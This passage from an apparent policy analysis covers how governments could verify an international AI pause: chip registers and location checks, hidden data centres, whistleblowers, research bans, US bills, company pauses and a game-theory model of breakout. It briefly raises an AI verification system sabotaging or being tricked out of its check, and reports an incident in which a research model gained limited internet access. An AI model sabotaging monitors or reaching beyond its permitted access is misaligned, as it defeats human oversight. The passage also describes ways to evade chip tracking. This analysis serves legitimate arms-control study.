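This is about five times the largest training run known to Epoch AI, which was for the model Grok 4. The stock has since grown, so 1 per cent of it would now provide proportionally more computation.

The same calculation gives how many hidden chips would be enough for smaller runs. Epoch AI also describes a data centre with 700,000 H100-equivalents and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, or about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Multiplying that figure by the number of hidden H100-equivalents gives the power the hidden site would need.

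| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million | Power | FLOP in a year | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.0004% | 0.13 MW | 10²⁴ | Limit in MIRI's draft treaty |
| 800 | 0.004% | 1.3 MW | 10²⁵ | Threshold in Anthropic's legislative proposal |
| 40,000 | 0.2% | 63 MW | 5 × 10²⁶ | Largest known run |
| 200,000 | 1% | 310 MW | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | Five times the largest known run |

In practice the missing chips would be spread among many smugglers, start-ups and firms with careless bookkeeping, and nobody could use them all for one model. But inspectors could not tell that from the count alone. A good register might show that no state had secretly gathered enough chips to match the leading companies, but no count of 20 million chips will ever be accurate to within 80, so inspectors would need other evidence to verify a limit as low as 10²⁴.

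### Asking a chip where it is

Inspectors could check a chip's location without visiting it. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored on it and returns. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the answer ten milliseconds after sending the number, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

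An operator can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster, so a quick reply is good evidence of the chip's location, while a slow one shows very little. The weak point is the chip's key, which Scher and Thiergart warn could be extracted and used to answer from Singapore while the chip worked elsewhere. A state laboratory that had the chip would have a much better chance of extracting the key than a smuggler would. The owner could also disconnect the chip. The register would then list it as missing and inspectors could demand to see it, but if the owner refused, they would not know where to look.

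*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Whether it could work across the industry became a political question in Washington, where the proposed Chip Security Act would require exporters to have a way to detect diverted chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

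The bill would also accept company attestations or inspections in place of signals from the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March refers to "periodic" audits. A smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can borrow the missing chips back for the day, so inspections should be random or at very short notice. The point is sound, though Rehman disclaims legal expertise. Someone also has to follow up on warnings, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the American agency responsible for export controls has so few resources that cracking down on smuggling has been almost impossible.

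As of mid-November, Congress was still negotiating over the bill. Even if it passes, it will provide only part of what a treaty would need, because it would help the US government track American chips abroad but give the Chinese government no information about the far larger number in Virginia or Texas.

### Looking for the building

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. A large AI data centre therefore needs rows of cooling equipment and either a large grid connection or its own power plant, and it takes months to build. Satellites can photograph the building work, and infrared sensors can pick up the heat. Electricity companies and the makers of transformers and cooling equipment keep records of large orders.

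The largest sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks them by name and finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A secret site with 200,000 H100-equivalents would need about the output of a mid-sized power station. Analysts would probably notice it, though they might mistake it for an ordinary data centre or a metalworks until inspectors got inside.

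The method weakens quickly as the site gets smaller. AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but the 1.3 megawatts that 800 chips need would not stand out among the factories, hospitals and office blocks that use as much. A state can also put a site underground or inside a building with another purpose. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images, financial audits and suppliers' records as supplements, which a determined state could evade even if everyone used them well. They add that the effort of hiding may give the project away. For example, only a few companies have built data centres under water, so a state that hired one would let more outsiders into the secret.

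### People who know

A big AI project needs hundreds of people, and any of them might talk. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini, without counting most of the builders and suppliers. Suppose 300 people know about a violation and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one reveals it that year is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78 per cent. If only 20 people know, the chance falls to under 10 per cent. A leak would be less likely in a police state, because whatever frightens one employee into silence probably frightens the others too.

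Whistleblowers therefore need protection that their own government cannot take away. Employees can recognise a false declaration only if they have seen it, so Baker and colleagues would let them read the relevant claims in confidence. They would also have employees meet inspectors regularly in person, since a meeting that everyone attends does not single out the one who talks. Financial rewards may also help. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests copying that scheme and offering asylum to informants and their families.

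In May 2026, the US Senate unanimously passed a bill to create a narrower whistleblower programme, for chip smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* (2026). The House still had to approve it.

Interviews can also catch people who never meant to reveal anything. Twenty engineers who have agreed on a false story may contradict one another over who ran an experiment or when a cluster was down for repairs. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff, but how much interviews reveal depends heavily on the conditions. Scher suggests that an official from the interviewee's own country might sit in to prevent misconduct, but in a repressive country the interviewee would be afraid of that official. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to question scientists without minders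 and to take them and their families abroad, but few scientists accepted. Better lie detectors would make interviews more informative, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them. Existing polygraphs are too unreliable to provide conclusive evidence.

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit insiders and trace the money that pays for chips and specialists, all without the suspect's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than its own inspectors. Cold War arms treaties allowed each side to monitor the other with satellites and other technical means, and forbade interference with that monitoring. An AI agreement could do the same. Smaller countries would have to rely on what the larger ones chose to tell them.

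However, espionage produces poor public evidence. A government that learns of a hidden site from a single informant may have to keep quiet to protect that person. The government may also be wrong, as American and British intelligence agencies were about Iraq's weapons programmes before the 2003 invasion. Inspectors could test such suspicions if they had a right to search. Scher proposes international warrants, approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention formally goes further by letting members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse. No member has ever used this right, which suggests that governments see serious drawbacks to making such a demand.

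AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more confident, arguing that inspectors who worked beside the staff, questioned them and examined the hardware could make an unapproved training run as hard to hide as a plane taking off in view of air traffic control. That seems fair for the laboratories and data centres where the inspectors work, but such inspections do not help with sites they have not been told about.

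### Why research is harder to find than training

Better methods weaken any limit on compute, so MIRI's draft treaty also bans some research. Scher, who helped write the draft, considers how governments could enforce such a ban but does not settle exactly what it should cover.

Secret research is hard to find because developing a new idea may take very little equipment. Scher cites a study of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Eight such chips could do that much computation in about four days and would draw roughly as much power as four electric ovens. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

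Some features of research help inspectors. Many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, and several of the most important innovations show their full benefit only at scale, so a secret group would need more chips to find out which of its ideas were useful. Few people can do the research. Scher's estimates range from thousands to tens of millions, depending on who is counted, but tens of thousands seems reasonable. Most companies and researchers also obey the law, and Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level.

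If that guess is right, the ban would be worth having even if some people evaded it. Suppose algorithms become six times more efficient each year at full research effort, and that the logarithm of this gain is proportional to effort. At 5 per cent of full effort, efficiency would rise by about 9 per cent a year (6⁰·⁰⁵ ≈ 1.09), and at 10 per cent of full effort, by about 20 per cent. The real figures would probably be higher, because the people who carried on would concentrate on the most promising ideas and might have AI systems to help them.

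The most important possibility is that AI systems will do the research alone. While research depends on people, an inspectorate can keep track of the few who are good at it. Once AI systems can do it without them, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. It will have few employees to interview or bribe, and the copies will not defect. One advantage, according to Scher, is that constant surveillance of an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of a person. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring AI engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. A state could remove that training from its own copies, but whoever removed it could reveal the project.

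### Scher's 28 methods

Scher lists 28 methods, though a few, such as educating researchers about the rules, are not strictly verification. Eight deal with covert projects. These mostly rely on the human sources described above, but they also include sting operations against people willing to join a secret project or rent it chips. Twelve are for organisations that have declared themselves, such as today's AI companies. Full-time auditors could work inside them, as American nuclear regulators have done at power plants since 1978. Several employees from different divisions could sign statements that no banned work was going on, and companies could register their research plans beforehand. These measures are cheap and would prevent accidental violations, but a company determined to cheat could lie on the forms.

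Scher thinks automated methods are the most promising for declared organisations. An AI system could read a company's code, experiment logs and documents, and alert inspectors only when it found apparent banned research. This would protect trade secrets much better than having a person read the material. But inspectors would have to be sure that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it, and the AI system might sabotage the check.

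Banned research could also be found by scanning the requests people send to AI models, and the models' answers, on chips that are already monitored. AI companies already scan for other misuse, but proving to a foreign inspector that the scan covers every chip is much harder. Running a model takes few chips, so even a small gap in coverage would matter.

One proposal is for inspectors to examine every large training run for methods that nobody has published or declared. A secret group with a small cluster may discover a better training method, but it will want to use a large cluster to get the full benefit, and the large ones are monitored. The discovery would therefore be of limited use even if the group's laboratory remained hidden. The proposal fails if the group has enough hidden chips to train the model itself, so it depends on an accurate count of chips.

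The other three methods try to stop dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. One version would limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data so that the model never became good at AI research. This would also make the model worse at much of the ordinary programming that people now pay for.

Several of the 28 methods would give a government unusual power over scientists. Software that reads researchers' messages for signs of banned work could just as easily look for dissent, and Scher warns of political repression and the suppression of legitimate research. Whistleblower channels carry much less of this risk and are ready to use, so they are a good place to start. Scher is unsure how easy it would be to verify a research ban overall, and regards secret data centres as the hardest part.

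### A smaller target every year

Distributed training makes those data centres harder to see. Scher and Thiergart give the example of sites with about 5,000 chips each that carry out one large run together. Eight of them would hold the 40,000 chips in the table, but each would draw about 8 megawatts instead of 63. The same number of chips would still be missing from the register, and more sites mean more builders, guards and engineers who might talk. A network might even use thousands of consumer machines, which a register of AI chips would not cover. Baker and colleagues think human sources could still expose such a network, because so many people would have to take part.

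Open-weight models also make secret research harder to detect, because someone who starts from a downloaded model can skip the long first stage of training, which needs the most chips in one place. The project would then need only enough hidden chips to run the model and test research ideas. A state could also steal a stronger model, since company security is unlikely to stop a well-equipped intelligence service, as Scher notes.

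These problems get worse over time. If the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold in a year and algorithms become six times more efficient, a missing 1 per cent of chips can do the equivalent of almost 16 times as much training as it could a year earlier. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement could permanently prevent a given capability from spreading. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced systems, so that governments have time to understand each new danger and build defences before the capability behind it becomes cheap. States that needed longer could also limit chip manufacturing, but everyone who uses AI for ordinary work would share the high cost.

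## How long would the missing parts take, and what is usable sooner?

If the United States and China agreed on AI limits next month, they could send inspectors into each other's data centres soon afterwards, but they could not yet install equipment that reveals what the chips are computing while protecting the owner's secrets, because nobody has finished developing it. Published estimates of how long that would take range from just under two years to about five, counting from the start of serious work. Until then, governments would have to use cruder methods that expose more secrets or leave more chips idle.

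### What the estimates cover

Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that inspections could begin immediately, but that the vast majority of other methods needed years of research first. They found a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip especially promising. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it exchanges data with, and its enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

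Harack and colleagues compared what states could verify today with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. They judged that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. States could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years; elsewhere, Harack and colleagues estimate "a few years". Even after five years, they give only a "maybe" to verifying a joint system for detecting and responding to computing emergencies.

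Baker and colleagues, IFP and Amodo don't estimate how long the missing parts would take, though Baker and colleagues judge that interviews and whistleblower programmes need little preparation. IFP reports that most of the promising technologies do not yet exist as working prototypes. Amodo expects the tools to gradually become more precise and harder to fool.

The two figures differ partly because they measure different things. Scher and Thiergart's two-year figure covers designing and testing one device. Harack and colleagues' figure covers a whole scheme, with monitoring hardware installed in data centres and a neutral facility to analyse the results. Their assumptions are also deliberately pessimistic: developers can train a model across many small sites with little loss, algorithms improve fast, armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover even that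 work. Governments that agreed to leave out military sites could finish sooner, but those sites would be an obvious hiding place.

Researchers disagree about what states could verify without new technology. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often replace better instruments, so many agreements are probably verifiable even if governments need them very soon. Harack and colleagues say that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today, in part because these researchers want checks compatible with state secrecy. The answer depends mainly on how much a frightened government would let a rival see, which engineers cannot determine.

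None of these periods started when its estimate was published. Scher and Thiergart gave theirs two years ago, and the device is not in use anywhere. Amodo dates the field to a paper published in 2020, a month before GPT-3. Six years later, the leading pilots run on a few racks of servers.

| Usable within | Parts | What they wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Incident line with named contacts; whistleblower channels; closer intelligence monitoring; company pauses; shutdown of known sites | A decision by leaders |
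| Months | Resident inspectors, chip counts and cameras; staff interviews; evaluators inside companies; slower links between groups of chips | Access to sites and trained staff |
| One to two years | A monitoring device for existing chips, designed and tested; most powers in the proposed SAFE AI Act, once it is law | Steady funding; a vote in Congress |
| Longer | Monitoring devices installed across both countries; a neutral data centre that both trust; new chips with security features that both accept | Vetting by rivals, manufacture, replacement of old chips |

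Only the lower half of the table is based on published durations. The upper half is inferred from how little new technology those parts need and from how soon two earlier measures began after they were agreed. The 1963 hotline began ten weeks after its agreement, and the 1988 missile inspections began less than seven months after theirs.

### Steps that have to wait for each other

If engineers started work on the secure processor today, testers would first attack a prototype and the engineers would repair it. A rival government's engineers would then examine the finished design for hidden functions. After a factory made the devices, the rival would compare samples with the approved design. Finally, crews would install the devices, and testers would attack the system again in a working data centre, where cables, cooling and staff create vulnerabilities that a laboratory doesn't have.

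If design takes nine months, attack and repair another nine, and vetting, manufacture and installation six each, the total is three years. These durations are invented, though the first two add up to a little less than Scher and Thiergart's limit. A government could shorten the sequence by spending more to overlap some steps. For example, it could order devices before testing ended and accept that it might have to scrap them, as vaccine makers did in 2020 when they manufactured doses before trials ended.

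Inviting the rival to examine each draft would save the most time, because it could vet the design while the work was still under way. IFP concedes that American government involvement might make other countries trust the technology less, and that ideally they would take part in the research or at least be able to observe it, but it still puts a quick start ahead of foreign participation. That is defensible for basic research, but with a device meant for Chinese data centres, the time saved early may be lost at the end, when Chinese engineers find a feature they cannot accept and the design has to change.

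Installation is less of an obstacle than it looks. If the world's 20 million H100-equivalents were all H100s in servers of eight, there would be 2.5 million servers. If two technicians spent an hour on each, the work would take 5 million working hours, or about six months for 5,000 people. The true number of servers is smaller because newer chips each count as several H100s. Adding people would speed up installation, but it would do little to speed up a dispute between two governments over a circuit diagram.

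### Why new chips must wait for old ones

Baker and colleagues say that security features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But first someone has to develop designs that both sides can inspect, and chip makers have to adopt them. A new AI chip commonly takes two years or more to go from design to mass production. Owners cannot add circuits to existing chips, so those chips will stay outside the system until they wear out or are removed.

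Even if every new chip had the features, the old chips would need other checks for as long as they worked. At the present rate of growth, the old chips would be a small minority within two years, but there would still be just as many of them, and 1 per cent of them, if hidden, would be enough for a record training run. An agreement that also limited chip production would prolong the problem, because fewer new chips would replace the old ones.

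States could buy and destroy the old chips, but 20 million of them would cost $600 billion at the replacement price of $30,000 each used earlier. Devices that fit beside existing chips are therefore the more urgent investment, although Baker and colleagues note that the strongest network taps would also require redesigned hardware around the chip.

### Crude substitutes

IFP expects that any reliable international agreement reached today would have to rely on large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns, both of which need little technology.

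Inspectors could live near the largest sites and keep watch around the clock. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five people, allowing for shifts and leave, so keeping two on duty at each of 200 sites would take 2,000. The American missile inspectorate of 1988 planned for up to 400. Most of the 2,000 would not need to be specialists, since they would be counting chips, guarding cameras and recording deliveries. This work would not interrupt the customers' computing, but it would reveal each site's layout and size, which would be useful to military planners. It would also show only that the chips had stayed where they were. To find out what the chips were doing, inspectors would have to read code and logs, which would expose the secrets that companies and armies most want to keep.

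Switching a site off reveals far less. Inspectors can seal the power supply, and satellites can detect that the cooling equipment has gone cold. Nobody has to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work, because all work has stopped. But everything the site did is lost, which could include medical research or fraud detection. If an hour of one H100's time is worth $2, closing the data centre with 700,000 H100-equivalents described earlier would cost about $34 million a day, or $12 billion a year. An owner who broke the seal could also be training again within days, so the other side would need to notice at once and already know how it would respond.

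A third possibility is to gather the chips in a few guarded places, which would make inspection cheaper and theft harder. Scher and Thiergart say governments must start centralising and tracking existing chips early. One reason is the power supply. Twenty million H100-equivalents need about 32 gigawatts. Spread over ten sites, that is 3.2 gigawatts each, nearly three times the supply of the 700,000-chip site. IFP cites an American government review in which new transmission lines took about ten years on average to plan, permit and build. States would more realistically close small sites and move their chips into large ones with spare power, which would take months. Customers would lose service during the move, and their data would have to be moved too. Whoever guarded the final sites would control most of the world's AI, and the sites would be obvious targets for an enemy to bomb.

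The cap on connection speeds mentioned earlier is a milder measure that leaves the chips in place. Scher and Thiergart describe, for example, groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. They think this needs physical access to the site and only minor changes to existing technology, but no access to anyone's code. Ordinary users would notice little, but developers could no longer use those chips for large training runs, including harmless ones.

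### The lead time of a law

An agreement also depends on whether a government can make its own companies comply. IFP thinks domestic enforcement may need no new technology, because the threat of legal action could be enough. But in the United States, much of the law that would create that threat is still in draft.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that could supply it. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up tests of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

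The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original version in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes it as an attempt to avoid a patchwork of state rules. IFP notes that the original version would have required developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send the Commerce Department regular confidential assessments of the risks from models they used internally. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill.

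Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already operates. Both bills would rely on independent organisations for testing.

Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving a government the power it would need to carry out an international limit, because it covers models that never leave the company. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, promised civil penalties and emergency powers against dangerous models in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well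 as before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing a model. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

But most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, they would take effect in September 2028. Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI systems will be better at AI research than the best people by then. Only the power to order an emergency halt would be available almost immediately. Some of the delay is reasonable, since officials have to write standards and hire people who can apply them. It is harder to see why reporting incidents or placing evaluators in companies should wait that long, when two companies already have evaluators on site.

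The 18 months would also begin only after a vote, and Congress has been slow to hold one. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that three other bills had no timetable for a vote. Later in September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

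The White House can act faster. Its "SI Force" (for super intelligence) has told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. But such orders can lapse just as quickly. In January 2024 the government used the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct industry for national defence, to collect information from AI developers. That September it proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent, but according to IFP it never finalised the rule. Foreign governments would therefore have reason to prefer American promises that are written into statute.

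A treaty would also require powers that a domestic safety law doesn't need, such as letting foreign inspectors into private buildings and passing company data to another state. Congress could add these powers to any of the three bills, to take effect only if a treaty came into force, so that it would not have to debate them in a crisis.

### Pilots and money

The most advanced trial of resident inspection is taking place inside AI companies. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that evaluators with employee-like access have begun work at Anthropic. According to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR staff have this access, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

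These arrangements provide information an inspectorate would need, such as which documents evaluators ask for and how often the company objects. They are easier than treaty inspections would be, because the companies invited the evaluators and can presumably end the arrangement. An American engineer may also speak more freely to METR than a Chinese engineer would to an official from Washington. Still, the evaluators were at work within weeks of Amodei's first essay on pacing, which suggests that a willing host can arrange access quickly.

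Governments could easily help the Amodo and Lucid Computing hardware pilots by listing the five or six claims they expect to need to verify. Amodo says it needs guidance on which claims matter most. Some tools can check several rules, but others fit only one, such as a rule that certain chips may run finished models but not train new ones. The list would keep engineers from spending a year on the wrong device.

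IFP wants a consortium of government, industry and charities to draw up such a list, with dates, because no organisation is now responsible for having the tools ready in time. Access to hardware is another bottleneck. One server with leading AI chips can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack more than $3 million, so a university group cannot easily afford to break one.

Part of the money could fund a contest. Each team would receive a cluster drawing less than a megawatt and sign mock agreements about its use. Teams would win prizes for breaking the agreements without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken them. This would compress several rounds of attack and repair into one programme. IFP admits that the contestants could not match a national intelligence service, so a device that survived the contest would still need to be tested by one.

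Prizes have worked for the related problem of making zero-knowledge proofs faster. The ZPrize competitions paid out more than $4 million, and the average speed-up ranged from 2.3-fold to 11.3-fold, with one category reaching 150-fold. An 11-fold improvement would cut the 18 days estimated earlier for a single answer to 1.6 days, and a 150-fold improvement would cut it to about three hours. Even three hours is far too slow for routine use, so such proofs belong among the slowest items on any schedule.

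A secure data centre could be ready sooner. IFP quotes an estimate by RAND, an American research institute, that a small one able to keep a model's weights safe for five years would cost $37 million to $50 million and need no fundamental breakthroughs. IFP would build it separately from the verifiable data centre it also recommends, because each monitoring device gives a thief one more way in. The National Science Foundation has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for laboratories that tackle problems neither universities nor industry can easily solve, and it could use some of that money for verification research without another vote in Congress.

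### What company pauses buy

A company can stop its own work in a day, without a treaty or inspectors. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI did so in September, when it paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and followed an incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. Training of its frontier models now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The eleven-day pause made little difference to how soon dangerous capabilities arrive, but any agreement could use the halt system, and a government order to stop would be more effective if the company had already practised stopping.

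Anthropic's pause was longer and narrower. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

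Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a much smaller effect on the danger. In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff and existing models keep finding better methods during the delay, and the January run starts with those methods. The delay gave Anthropic time to prepare for one model. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, since a company may lose a good part of its lead through a delay that barely changes when the field as a whole reaches a threshold.

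Amodei proposes that all frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to develop the next one. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment. Lifland projects that a 14-day wait at every step would postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the projected delays are about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These longer figures generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

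Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, looked further ahead, to superintelligence, and found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are longer than a single wait because each new generation of models has its own. They remain modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Like Lifland, Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their result is not independent support for his. The August version of that forecasting model also did not predict the acceleration METR measured this autumn.

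A simple upper limit on the time gained does not depend on the model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the critical level. Six 14-day waits would then gain at most 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one. Häggström considers the offer hopelessly inadequate, which is right if the aim is to gain time for building verification. The offer still has some use as a rehearsal, because Anthropic will have to decide which models count as advancing the frontier and show that nobody used them early, and a treaty would need answers to the same questions.

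### Six months' warning, and three years'

Suppose new evidence convinced both governments tomorrow that a dangerous threshold was six months away. In the first weeks, they could staff the incident line, open whistleblower channels and ask their companies to pause. They could also switch off the largest training sites and let the other side seal the power supply. Over the following months, they could recruit inspectors, count chips, install cameras and begin interviews. Washington would have to act through executive orders or an emergency statute, because the 18-month provisions of the SAFE AI Act would be too slow to help. Intelligence agencies would have to watch for undeclared sites, and IFP expects them to do most of this work if a deal comes before the verification technology is ready.

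The result would be an expensive freeze on the biggest and most visible computing. Governments could not permit safe research and forbid dangerous research on the same chips, because nobody could verify which was which without seeing everything. They also could not enforce a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP.

With three years, they could do all of that with less haste and add some precision. Congress could pass a law, and most of its provisions could have been in force for a year or more. The monitoring device for existing chips could be designed, tested against attacks, vetted, manufactured and installed, if nothing serious went wrong and the two sides examined it together from the start. Many data centres could then stay open under narrow rules. Three years is within the "few years" that Harack and colleagues mention but short of their five, so the neutral data centre might not be ready for its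 most demanding work. New chips would have started to arrive, but the old ones would still be running.

Lifland and colleagues expect AI to overtake the best human researchers in 2027, so a three-year warning would have had to come in 2024. If they are right, governments are in or near the six-month case, and would have to start with a crude freeze and develop its replacement while the freeze lasted. On the three-year schedule above, a freeze that began six months into the work would have to hold for two and a half years before the monitoring devices could replace it.

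## How long could a pause hold once it began?

A freeze of two and a half years would last only if both governments kept preferring it to cheating. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates when that preference would fail. In the main example, two rival countries would voluntarily keep up a pause for just under 19 months. The exact length depends on numbers chosen for illustration. More generally, a voluntary pause has a limit because the later a country starts to cheat, the faster it can catch up, as long as both countries keep adding chips.

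### How a six-month lead can last a year

The model has a leader and a follower, which readers will take to be the United States and China. The follower's own research adds an amount *a* to its capability each month. The follower also learns from the leader by copying published methods, stealing secret ones, or training on the outputs of the leader's models (distillation). Gan calls this learning "diffusion" and assumes that it closes a fixed share *d* of the remaining gap *G* each month. The follower's speed is therefore *a* + *dG*.

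If the leader halts, the gap shrinks, and every month there is less left to copy. The follower's own research has to do more and more of the work. It draws level after

*T* = (1/*d*) × ln(1 + *dG*/*a*) months

Suppose the follower is 100 units behind the leader. Each month its own research adds 3.4 units, and diffusion closes 13.3 per cent of the remaining gap. At first the follower gains 16.7 units a month, so it is six months behind a leader moving at the same speed. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks and the follower gains less from diffusion. After six months, 31 units remain and diffusion has fallen from 13.3 units a month to about 4. Closing the rest takes another six months, so a six-month lead takes twelve months to close.

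In the full model, research also speeds up as AI improves and compute grows. To reproduce a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, Gan has to assume that 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, a share nobody has measured. The two targets come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. These estimates are judgements, and the diffusion share is sensitive to them. In the simple formula, a year of catch-up time implies a share of 94 per cent if the lead is four months and 58 per cent if it is eight.

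### What would deter a breakout

Suppose both countries agree to pause, but either might attempt a breakout, meaning a secret advance that breaches the agreement. Gan assigns each country the same payoffs, in arbitrary units. Survival is worth 1. Full strategic control is worth 4, and the countries split this equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Development lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

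- Both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- A breakout the rival doesn't answer in time: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- Both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- Waiting while the rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. Monitoring helps because a country that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own programme, which leaves the cheater with 1.0 instead of 3.2. "In time" means within the response window, *w*. For a breakout by the follower, *w* is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart.

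Findings arrive at random, at an average rate of *m* a month, so the chance that inspectors find nothing within the window is e^(−*mw*). Cheating doesn't pay if

3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5

This rearranges to *mw* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383, so inspectors need to average at least 0.383/*w* findings a month. With a 12-month window, that is 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months.

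Each country must also prefer a monitored pause to a race. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, and a mutual pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither will accept a monitoring rate above 1.5/27 = 0.0556. Deterring cheating requires a rate of at least 0.383/*w*, so the window must be at least 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than the pause raises it.

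### Why the window shrinks

While countries comply with a pause, the capability gap stays the same, but their data centres keep growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. A country that starts cheating a year into the pause can therefore do research twice as fast as it could at the start, with the same gap to close.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
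|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
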